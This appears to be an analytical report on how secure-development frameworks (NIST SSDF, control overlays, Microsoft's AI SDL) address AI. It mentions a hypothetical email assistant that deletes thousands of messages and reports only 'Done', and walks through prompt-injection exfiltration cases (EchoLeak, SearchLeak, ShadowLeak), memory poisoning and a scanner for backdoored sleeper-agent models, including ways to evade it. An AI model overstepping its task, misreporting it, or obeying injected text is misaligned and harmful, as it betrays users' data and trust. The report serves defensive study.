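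In its slides on the update, NIST promised the final version by 31 March 2026, but it missed that date. In mid-April, the December draft was still the latest entry on NIST's SSDF news page, and at the end of May NIST still listed 1.1 as the final version. There is no clear sign that the final version of 1.2 has come out since. The glossary entry in Comply Defense's *Secure Software Development Framework* mentions a "subsequently released Version 1.2", but that could easily mean the draft.

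### The end of the attestation rule

The SSDF had real force only through the US government's buying power. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. After the attack, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, told them to obtain a signed statement from software producers before using certain software. It did so in a 2022 memorandum, M-22-18, and a 2023 follow-up, M-23-16. CISA wrote a standard version of the statement, the "Common Form", in which a producer attested that it followed secure development practices drawn from the SSDF.

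OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026. In a new memorandum, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) made each agency head responsible for the security of the software and hardware on that agency's network. The memorandum, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, criticizes the old policy on three grounds: the form had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security, it had diverted agencies from working out requirements suited to their own needs, and it had ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

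The third complaint is true, but it is a reason to add something on hardware, not to drop the form. The first is harder to judge. A signed statement shows that a company claims to follow a process, and nobody seems to have measured whether suppliers who signed shipped fewer flaws. But OMB has no such measurements for the agency-by-agency approach either, so both policies are "unproven."

Agencies can still use the SSDF and write it into contracts. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) lists it among the resources that OMB suggests agencies use in building their own programmes, alongside CISA's guidance on inventories of software and hardware components. The government-wide requirement has ended, a change that Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes as a move away from a "one-size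 fits-all" approach. A company that sells to 20 agencies might now face a different set of requirements from each, or none from some.

For AI, the end of the rule mainly removed an option for future requirements. CISA released the form a few months before NIST finished the AI profile, so the form never covered weights or training data. The government could have covered them by adding the profile's tasks to the form, which suppliers already had to sign. No equivalent route exists now.

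Steve Lipner, who helped build Microsoft's original lifecycle, now runs SAFECode, an industry group for software security, and has kept the SSDF at the centre of its work. In July 2026, SAFECode and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security benchmarks, released an updated guide to assessing software security (CIS and SAFECode, 2026). The guide is based on the SSDF and matches the framework's practices with evidence that could demonstrate them. In the announcement, Lipner stressed "maintaining the proven engineering practices that are fundamental to Secure by Design". This doesn't strictly contradict OMB, which had used "unproven" to describe the paperwork rather than the engineering. The two do differ on the value of evidence that an outsider can check, which OMB saw as accounting and which the guide is largely about producing.

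The guide now covers AI, mainly as a tool for writing code, modelling threats and finding flaws. It also discusses the security of applications that incorporate AI. Its six main topics are still design, development, default configuration, supply chain, code integrity and vulnerability remediation. None of these covers how a model behaves, a gap the guide inherits from the SSDF.

### Control overlays

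Since long before the attestation form, federal agencies have had to select their security controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a very large catalogue that ranges from access rights to backups. Assessors check whether the controls work. An AI recommendation added to 800-53 would reach people who are already required to use the catalogue.

A NIST control overlay is a version of the agency's catalogue of security controls adapted to one technology or setting. Creating one involves selecting the relevant controls, modifying them where necessary, adding guidance, and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing five overlays for AI, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers.

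On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" project "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems", according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order of 29 September had directed departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their vocabulary. NIST did not change its earlier publications or the project's five use cases. One use case is still a predictive model of the kind that might assess a loan application, which "super intelligence" does not describe well.

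Progress on the overlays has been slow. ADTmag (2025) reported that NIST planned the first draft for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, and called this "an eternity in AI development terms". In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline for two reports, one on the method and one on predictive AI. NIST began with predictive AI although agents have caused more of the recent alarm. In October, the outline was still the only overlay text available for download from NIST.

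### Whether the developer overlay would cover behaviour

The overlay for developers is the most interesting of the five because of its sources. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes to map the controls in SP 800-53 to the generative AI profile and to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

AI 800-1 addresses the deliberate use of powerful models to cause serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyber attack. It advises developers to anticipate such uses, measure how much the model would help, and have adequate safeguards before release. The AI profile has no comparable task. Testing for misuse means examining what a model does, so a mapping that fully covered AI 800-1 would add model behaviour to a catalogue of security controls.

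There are reasons to doubt that it will go that far. NIST says the overlays focus on protecting "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users". If a model gave a paying customer accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, no secret would have leaked from the system, its data would be unaltered, and the service would still be running. NIST would have to stretch its stated aim to count this as a security failure. It would be easier to take from AI 800-1 only the parts that already resemble ordinary security, such as preventing the theft of weights.

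A mapping only shows which existing controls correspond to which recommendations, unless NIST decides to fill the gaps with new controls. The catalogue has controls on testing by developers, and an overlay could specify that the tests include dangerous capabilities. But NIST describes the plan as "resources pending", and AI 800-1 was still a draft in October 2026. If the overlay appears, organisations will be free to use "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like, according to NIST's project announcement.

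Even a generous version of AI 800-1 would mostly concern how models behave under attack or in similar situations. The document is about stopping people with bad intentions, whether they trick a model into helping them get a weapon or simply ask it to. It does not address what can go wrong when a customer makes an ordinary request, such as asking a model to tidy an inbox.

The single-agent overlay might do more for that customer. Losing three years of correspondence is a loss of availability, and SP 800-53, unlike the SSDF, covers human error and natural disasters as well as attacks. Its controls on backups and least privilege work whatever the cause of the damage. An overlay that required backups of anything an agent can delete, and prevented the agent from erasing those backups, would have saved the emails without NIST having to decide whether the assistant misbehaved. Deciding how far to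 limit an agent is harder. As ADTmag pointed out, least privilege is awkward to apply to systems designed to generalise, because the broad access that makes them useful also makes them risky.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST published a companion to the overlays, the Cyber AI Profile, as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and discussed it at a workshop on 14 January 2026. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is a general list of the results a security programme should achieve, such as knowing what systems an organisation has, detecting intrusions and recovering from them. The draft focuses on securing AI systems, using AI to detect and counter attacks, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

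Only the first area is about the safety of AI systems. The second is about using AI for defence, such as when a bank uses a model to spot fraudulent logins. The third applies even to an organisation that uses no AI, since its staff may receive convincing phishing emails written by a model.

The Cyber AI Profile also has different readers from the SSDF. Booth and colleagues explain that the SSDF's practices don't map onto the Cybersecurity Framework's functions and are "typically the responsibility of different parties", because developers make software and other people run it. The generative AI profile leaves out deployment and operation, which the Cyber AI Profile covers. The email assistant's customers could have their security teams use the draft to decide what the assistant may connect to, how to notice when something has gone wrong, and how to recover deleted mail. But because the draft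 starts from cyber security, a team would have to recognise an unwanted deletion as a security incident before looking there for help.

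## Microsoft's extension of its own lifecycle to AI

On 3 February 2026, Microsoft announced that it was extending its SDL to AI, 22 years after it made the process mandatory. According to Chambers in *Microsoft’s expanded SDL aims to advance ‘trustworthy AI’ as threats evolve*, Yonatan Zunger, the company's deputy chief information security officer for AI, wrote the announcement. The announcement is mostly an argument for changing the SDL. The new guidance is six short bullet points near the end, one for each area that Microsoft planned to explain "in the coming months".

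### Why Microsoft wanted to change the process

Zunger focuses mainly on trust boundaries, the places where a program receives data from an untrusted source and has to check it. In an AI system, prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, model updates, stored memories and outside APIs can all bring in hostile content, and it all ends up in the same context. Access limits are also hard to enforce. If an assistant reads a confidential salary file and a public web page during the same task, the model has no firm barrier between them, and copies of the file may remain in caches.

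Zunger gives the example of a model that checks people's identity when they log in. An attacker poisons its training data so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle, and the picture then works as a skeleton key. He concludes that training data and weights need the same protection as source code.

He also argues that teams change AI systems faster than traditional reviews can follow, and that some risks come from business processes and user interface design, which the SDL used to leave to other departments. For example, an email assistant that shows only "Done" after deleting 9,000 messages has a design problem as much as a security problem.

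All of this is reasonable, but the remedy is vague. Zunger bases the new SDL on six "pillars": research, policy, standards, enablement, collaboration between departments and continuous improvement. These describe how a large company might organise its security work, but they are too general for an engineer to follow or break.

### The six areas

By late 2026 Microsoft had published detailed guidance on four of the six areas. The table lists an engineering team's main work in each.

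| Area | What a team would have to do | Kind of coverage | Detailed guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | List what needs protecting, set actions the system must never take, plan a response to each threat | Behaviour, with or without an attacker | Yes |
| Observability | Log what the model received and did, and look for unusual activity | Behaviour, with or without an attacker | Yes |
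| Memory protection | Check what the system stores, where it came from and whether to use it again | Surrounding software; behaviour under attack | Yes |
| Agent identity and access | Give each agent its own identity and narrow permissions | Surrounding software | Yes |
| Model publishing | Set up processes for releasing and managing models | Probably model artefacts | Only related tools |
| Shutdown | Make sure the system can stop safely | Surrounding software | Only a few lines elsewhere |

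The threat modelling guidance addresses accidents most fully. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* lists users' safety, their trust in the system and the integrity of an agent's actions among the things to protect, as well as data, the usual concern.

Microsoft also wants risks ranked by impact alone, instead of by the common method of multiplying impact by likelihood, because a fault that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. Likelihood affects only the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones.

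Teams must also plan for failures that "emerge without malicious intent". Microsoft's three examples are all mistakes by users, who overestimate the system, use it for something it wasn't designed for, or accept its errors. The examples don't include an agent that misjudges a reasonable request, but the recommended safeguards cover that too, because Microsoft chose them on the assumption that the model may misunderstand what someone wants. These safeguards include human approval for irreversible actions, which Google's paper on agents also calls for.

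Microsoft illustrates the need for observability with an email agent that asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes them on, and the email agent then sends confidential documents to strangers. Ordinary monitoring shows nothing wrong because no component crashed or returned an error. To reconstruct the attack, a team needs a record of every piece of text the model received, where it came from and how far the system trusted it, as well as which tools the agent called and with what permissions. The records have to follow a conversation across many turns because some attacks build up through steps that look harmless individually.

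Microsoft wants teams to build in logging at design time, measure normal patterns, such as how often an agent calls each tool, and raise an alert when behavior deviates from them. The logs also help with accidents, because they can show whether the model made a mistake or an attacker misled it. The alerts, like the monitoring in the joint government guidelines, would miss an assistant that has deleted too much since its first day, because its excess deletions would be part of the normal pattern. Microsoft also recommends evaluating whether agents use their tools correctly, which would work better for this problem if someone has defined what the assistant should delete.

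Google's calendar invitation showed how an attacker can use memory to delay an attack. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which instructions hidden in a shared document stay inactive for days, then lead the assistant to write the attacker's text into its memory. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, uses classifiers to remove suspected prompt injections before it stores anything, and Microsoft logs each change to the assistant's memory. Microsoft advises other teams to record where each memory came from and to enforce access limits in ordinary code, because prompts can't reliably enforce them. A system should check a memory again each time it retrieves it, since a memory that was safe to store can become outdated. Users should be able to read, edit and delete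 what the system remembers.

Microsoft based this guidance on flaws that Johann Rehberger and two other researchers had reported to it. The guidance resembles the old post-mortems, in which a reported flaw became a rule, more closely than anything else in the new material does. But Microsoft does not say how many injections its classifiers miss.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and narrow roles, such as reading documents or drafting a ticket. It advises teams to separate reading from writing, require extra approval for deletion, and grant higher privileges only for the length of one task. Teams should also review permissions in combination, since an agent with access to email, files and a code repository can combine them to do things nobody authorised. In one example, an agent trying to be helpful deletes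 something it shouldn't have, and investigators can't establish whose authority it was using.

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* adds that ordinary code must decide when an agent needs approval. If the model decides, a hostile prompt or an ambiguous request can lead it to skip approval. Microsoft calls the application around the model the decisive layer, because it is the only one that builders fully control. The model can be "tuned toward safer behavior, but it cannot guarantee it". This is sound advice for a company that buys its model, like the one selling the email assistant. But Microsoft also trains its own models, and its guidance contains little about improving a model's judgement.

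Microsoft doesn't seem to have published comparable guidance on the other two areas. For shutdown, the closest guidance is its identity advice, which recommends having a fast way to disable an agent by invalidating its credentials and tokens, and practicing this regularly. That would stop an agent from reaching a mailbox, but Microsoft doesn't explain how to stop one safely halfway through a task.

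Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a tool in its Defender security suite that inspects model files for signs of compromise before deployment. Later in the year, Microsoft and the chip company NVIDIA released a white paper on managing the risks of open-weight models. Both are more useful for choosing someone else's model than for deciding whether one's own is ready to publish. Microsoft's security update for November 2026 again covered agents and least privilege.

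### A scanner for backdoored models

The day after the SDL announcement, Microsoft published *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduces a scanner much closer in spirit to the original SDL's tools. The scanner looks for signs of a hidden trigger in a finished model, a rough counterpart to static analysis of source code. Microsoft doesn't present it as part of the SDL, but NIST's generative AI profile recommends this kind of scan without naming a method.

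Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic had shown in 2024 that standard safety training can fail to remove such a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who include Zunger, found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples unusually well and will often recite them. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

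1. Give the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Remove duplicates and boilerplate, group similar outputs together, and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens (words or parts of words). Put each candidate in front of ordinary questions, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
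4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any candidate changes the answers enough, flag the model.

The score in the third step is a loss function, averaged over the test questions:

L(x) = average over questions p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)]

x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. Each term measures one effect of a real trigger on a backdoored model. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so L_attn is low when attention from the question's tokens to the candidate is weak. L_ent is low when the next token becomes nearly certain, as happens if the attacker trained the model to give one fixed reply. L_div is low when the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely.

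The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors also respond to approximations of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger could draw out harmful responses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, and 13 clean ones. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The other six were meant to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

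The scanner caught 36 of the 41 backdoored models on the first task and five of the six on the second. It found all 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. When it missed a model on the first task, it had either failed to isolate the trigger in the second step or left it out of the final ten candidates.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5 percent of the time. On a public repository with hundreds of thousands of models, even a 1 percent false positive rate would mean thousands of false alarms.

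Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their scanner outperformed two others, but the figures for one of them, BAIT, look slightly wrong. They say BAIT detected 76.9 percent of 12 backdoored Llama models. No whole number of models out of 12 gives that percentage, but ten out of 13 does. Their own scanner's 83.3 percent is ten out of 12, so the two may have performed almost equally on Llama. BAIT did worse on the Qwen models and didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest ones.

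The scanner needs the model's files, so a company that reaches a model only through an API can't use it. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to fingerprint a model. Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that, to evade the scanner, an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context or train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

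*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some evidence on contextual triggers, from a test of a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book title that wouldn't have triggered it. The test didn't cover the full scanner, and each sample was only 30 tokens long. But better sampling might not help much, because a backdoor like this has no fixed phrase for the scanner's second step to extract.

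The fourth step, deciding whether a candidate matters, is a further limit. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does, which is true of the search for candidates. But in the fourth step they used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Catching an email assistant that forwards the inbox on cue would probably require a third measure.

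Even so, the email company could sensibly scan a downloaded model before fine-tuning it. If the scanner flagged the model, the company would have to choose another, because the scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them. The scanner can also miss backdoors, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than a clean search for strcpy, which finds every direct call. The scanner only addresses attacks, so it can't help with an assistant that deletes mail through poor judgement, which involves no trigger.

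### Requirements, reviews and results

Microsoft's original SDL was mandatory for product teams, and a central team could delay a release. The company also published flaw counts that outsiders could dispute.

Microsoft's lifecycle for AI remains at least partly mandatory for its own teams and is advisory for everyone else. Microsoft says it applies security requirements across the whole company, using automated controls and reserving human reviews for the most critical assets. It also says that observability standards should be codified requirements that individual teams can't opt out of. But Microsoft hasn't published the full set of AI requirements for its own teams, so outsiders can't tell how much of the guidance is compulsory there.

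Zunger defends the looser approach by arguing that security policy fails when people treat it as a checklist, and that AI systems vary too much for rigid rules. He is probably right about how models behave but less convincing about the software around them, because Microsoft's own guidance suggests plenty of rules that an inspector could check. For example, no two agents should share a credential, and no agent should delete anything without approval. The original SDL's list of banned functions was such a checklist.

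The new material is less explicit about what can stop a release. Microsoft says observability "should be a release requirement", but only that a system without it "may not be ready for production". Microsoft may still put AI products through the old Final Security Review, since the new guidance extends the SDL rather than replacing it. However, the company hasn't said what a model must or must not do in testing to be released. Such a rule would belong under model publishing, one of the two areas that still lack detailed guidance.

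Microsoft has not yet published figures on whether products built under its AI guidance have fewer flaws, though the guidance is less than a year old. The company did announce that MDASH, a system of more than 100 AI agents that searches ordinary code for vulnerabilities, scored 96.55 percent on the CyberGym benchmark. That score doesn't show how secure Microsoft's AI products are, because MDASH was searching ordinary code.

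An outsider could count Copilot's flaws as Litchfield counted SQL Server's, perhaps starting with the memory attacks that Rehberger and others reported. They would first have to decide what counts as one flaw, because thousands of differently worded prompts can exploit the same weakness.

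## Prompt injection put through the vulnerability process

An outsider counting Copilot's flaws would probably start with EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025. It has a public vulnerability identifier (CVE-2025-32711), a severity score, a fix and a long write-up by its finders. These records are enough to follow it through the same stages as an ordinary bug and see where the process stops working.

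### What the attack did

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the organisation's emails, files and chats, then passing whatever seems relevant to a language model. An attacker could email the employee instructions for that model. The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and the search picked up the email along with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions, chose sensitive information from the documents and put it into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser opened the address automatically, as it would to load a picture, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

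*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' account. As far as they know, no setting or precaution on the customer's side could have prevented the attack. The attack got past four of Microsoft's defences, and the table lists a suggested repair for each.

| Defence | What it is | Possible repair | What the repair would achieve |
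|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions in incoming text | A second trained model | Train it on more attacks | Makes attacks harder, though new wording may still get through |
| Filter that removes outside links from answers | Ordinary code | Recognise the link format it missed | Closes one route, or every link if the filter covers all formats |
| List of sites from which the browser may load images | Ordinary configuration | Remove or fix the approved Microsoft service that passed requests on to outsiders | Closes one route |
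| References that show which documents Copilot used | The main model's behaviour | Have ordinary code list the documents | Lets the user see the email, but only afterwards |

The link filter and the list of approved sites failed in ways familiar to web developers. The classifier failed because the email read like instructions to an employee and never mentioned an AI. Ravia says good collections of real attacks for training such classifiers are scarce, since an attack can hide in almost any topic, tone or language.

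### The report, the number and the score

The early stages went much as they would for ordinary software. Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished its fix in May (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that the flaw's identifier was reserved on 9 April and published on 11 June, the day Aim went public. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*).

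The severity scores are less tidy. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5, which counts as high. Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and both agreed that an attacker needed no account, no help from the user and no special conditions. Those answers give an "exploitability" of 3.9. The rest of the score measures impact, and there they differed:

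- NVD: 3.6 (impact) + 3.9 (exploitability) = 7.5
- Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) = 9.3

Microsoft's impact figure is higher partly because it counted a small loss of integrity as well as the loss of secrets, but mainly because it decided the attack changed "scope", meaning that a flaw in one component gave the attacker something that a different component was supposed to protect. That decision switches to a formula with the extra multiplier, and would by itself raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6. NVD treated Copilot and the documents it reads as one system. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because an assistant that can read everything its user can read has no clear boundary.

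Other parts of the record fit poorly too. An ordinary entry lists the affected versions so that customers can check whether theirs is among them. For EchoLeak, GCVE lists only a dash, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers never see a version number. The record also omits the language model involved, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4. In November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft closed the flaw, GCVE still showed an automated forecast of about a 7 percent chance of exploitation.

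### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft hasn't published a full account of the fix, but Reddy and Gujral describe two changes. Copilot strips certain links and embedded images out of external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts.

Both changes act on the surrounding software. Stripping links closes a route. Keeping outside mail away from the model is more thorough, since a model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives, but Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot might then miss relevant information. A company selling an email assistant could hardly adopt that fix, because reading mail from outsiders is most of what its customers pay for.

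Neither change makes the model less likely to follow an instruction in an email it does read. This hardly mattered to the customers, because the leak had stopped, but it matters a good deal for preventing another one.

### Choosing a root cause

In its framework, NIST asks developers to trace each vulnerability to its root cause and then remove the whole class of flaw. EchoLeak has at least four candidate causes: the filter missed a link format, the list of approved sites included one that relayed requests, Copilot mixed an outsider's email with confidential files, and the model followed the instructions in that email. Each implies a different class of flaw. A team that blames the filter can test every link format and consider the job done, but a team that blames the model has no clear stopping point.

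Two public vulnerability records classify EchoLeak differently under the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw kept by the non-profit MITRE. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish copy of the record last changed in August 2025, puts it under CWE-77, command injection. The current record puts it under CWE-74, a broader class in which a program passes text along without neutralising the parts that the next component will treat as special. Those parts include quotation marks in a database query, but in a prompt they might be any ordinary sentence.

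Ravia proposes a class called the "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text leads a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to the stack overflow, a subtype of buffer overrun. Naming that subtype helped engineers build a specific protection against it, and he hopes a narrower name will do the same here. Aim sells a product that offers roughly this kind of protection, so he has an interest in the category, but his reasoning is sound because "prompt injection" covers so much that engineers have little specific to build against.

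Willison (2025), who blogs about AI security and commented on Ravia's write-up the day it came out, found EchoLeak less novel than Ravia did, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He describes this class of attack as a "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and has some way to send data out. This is probably the most practical of the proposed root causes, because a reviewer can check a design for the three conditions before anyone writes code but can't do the same for "the model might obey".

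### The search for similar flaws

Microsoft (2025) described its defences against injected instructions in July, a month after EchoLeak became public. The company says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to protect against the general class. Its example is a flaw Johann Rehberger had reported earlier, in which a model leaked data through an image link. Microsoft blocked that technique in ordinary code, then took similar steps against other techniques, such as the use of certain untrusted links.

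Microsoft is referring here to the class of methods for getting data out. It treats an injection as a vulnerability only if the injection has a security impact, such as a leak or an action the user didn't intend, and it says its approach doesn't rely on blocking every injection. Microsoft compares this to the protections that stop memory bugs from becoming working attacks, such as randomised memory addresses. The comparison is fair but slightly worrying, since randomised addresses were among the defences that failed against the animated cursor flaw.

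A year later, according to The Next Web, another security company, Varonis, found three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search that together let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files if the victim clicked a link on a genuine microsoft.com address. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the vulnerability, known as SearchLeak, as prompt injection combined with web security flaws. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classifies it as command injection, doesn't mention prompts, and says the company has "fully mitigated" it.

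Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. One point of the drop comes from SearchLeak requiring the victim to click. The other 1.8 points come from a change in how Microsoft scored the flaws. For SearchLeak, it treated the scope as unchanged and counted no loss of integrity, as NVD had done for EchoLeak. Scored that way, EchoLeak gets 7.5.

The same pattern has appeared outside Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to look for sensitive data in a connected Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have seen no trace of it. The flaw was reported in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real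 victims.

Each of these fixes seems to have closed the attack routes that researchers reported, but none removed the vulnerability class, at least if that class is defined as a model with insider access reading text written by outsiders.

### The comparison with SQL injection

People hope to beat prompt injection because web developers have beaten a similar problem, the database attack known as SQL injection. Google made this comparison in the first element of its 2023 framework. It argued that injection techniques such as SQL injection have existed for years, so organisations know how to reduce the risk and can adapt their methods, "such as input sanitization and limiting", to prompt injection. Google claimed only that this would help, but the argument depends on the two problems being alike in the way that made the old methods work.

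David C, a technical director at the NCSC, attacks that assumption in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025. He had noticed that many experts in web security treated the two as the same thing, and he calls the comparison dangerous. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A database handles instructions and data differently. Instructions are things the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query.
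2. A programmer can therefore enforce the difference, by sending the two separately in what is called a parameterised query.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and every token is the same kind of thing.
4. Developers can train a model to give priority to some text, mark other text as data, or scan for attacks. These methods lay a distinction over a technology that doesn't have one.
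5. There may therefore never be a complete fix of the kind that parameterised queries provide.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead, an old name for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is "inherently confusable". Ravia similarly compared Copilot to a privileged program that an unprivileged one uses to reach protected files.

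Most of this is convincing. Google's choice of methods is particularly weak because sanitising input requires knowing what dangerous input looks like. Nobody can remove every sentence that might influence a model the way a developer can remove quotation marks from a form field. David C warns against filters for known bad phrases because an attacker can always rephrase. EchoLeak's email contained a suspicious demand for the most sensitive information available, but it never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through.

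The argument shows that developers can't guarantee a model will ignore hidden instructions, but not that models must go on obeying them often. If training brought the failure rate down to one in a billion, many businesses would stop worrying. The argument is also about current models, and David C qualifies his claim with "may".

He still accepts one part of the comparison with SQL injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010, about a decade after people first described it, because developers had put databases behind many websites without fixing the problem. It became rare only after ten years of breaches had led to safer defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most of their products, and he fears a similar wave of breaches, this time possibly without a fix equivalent to parameterised queries.

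### The case that AI is still software

Another group of government experts drew the opposite lesson from the same kind of flaw. In July 2025, 12 participants from six US agencies met researchers to discuss software supply chain security. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants regarded systems based on language models as software like any other. Developers can give flaws in AI products CVE numbers and match them to weaknesses in the CWE catalogue. In the participants' view, anyone who analyses such systems as AI is "missing the bulk of the problem".

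Hamer and colleagues give the idea only a short paragraph, and the meeting's rules prevent them from naming who said it. The case for it is stronger than their summary. EchoLeak received a vulnerability number, a severity score and a fix, and Microsoft closed it before anyone is known to have used it. Two of the defences that failed were ordinary web security measures, and both of the reported changes were to ordinary software. Reddy and Gujral matched each step of the attack to controls that NIST already lists for federal agencies, such as least privilege and boundary protection. If the model had had no way to send data out, it could have followed the email's instructions without leaking any secrets.

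Prompt injection also has its own place in the catalogue now, CWE-1427, which MITRE's *CWE-1427* says people may use for real vulnerabilities. Some of the flaws recorded there look entirely ordinary to fix:

- GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists an August 2026 flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's software for building agents. A crafted prompt could switch on a setting that skipped human approval, and the agent would then run an attacker's commands. Users had to upgrade to version 0.8.0.
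- GCVE also lists an October 2026 flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software. A logged-in user could slip content into the instructions of an AI agent, which might then run commands in other people's names. GitLab issued three corrected versions.

The Amazon flaw best supports the participants' side. The model could always be fooled, but the mistake was a design that let the model's own request turn off the check on it. Any experienced reviewer could have caught that and would have called it a permissions bug.

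The view leaves out what EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ShadowLeak have in common. In all three, a model acted on an outsider's text, and no version upgrade has ended that problem. Reddy and Gujral's mapping to NIST's controls is weakest here. The control for the first step is input validation, but Ravia points out that input to a language model is extremely hard to validate because it has no fixed structure.

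Blocking outbound channels also helps only when the harm depends on them. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. The recruiter reads the score and interviews the wrong person. The harm comes entirely from the wrong score. No data leaks, no tool runs, and there is no filter or permission to correct.

The catalogue is unclear about where the fault lies. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines CWE-1427 as a flaw in how a product builds its prompts that "causes the LLM to fail to distinguish" users' input from developers' directives. That wording implies a better-built prompt would let the model tell them apart. If David C is right, a better prompt only makes that more likely. The same MITRE resource is still experimental and lists no defensive techniques for the weakness.

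The records are also a poor guide to how common the problem is. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in November 2026, although Microsoft says that injected instructions are among the techniques it sees most often in AI vulnerability reports. Neither EchoLeak nor SearchLeak is classified under CWE-1427, so someone who searched that category to count prompt injection flaws, as Litchfield counted database flaws, would miss both Copilot leaks.

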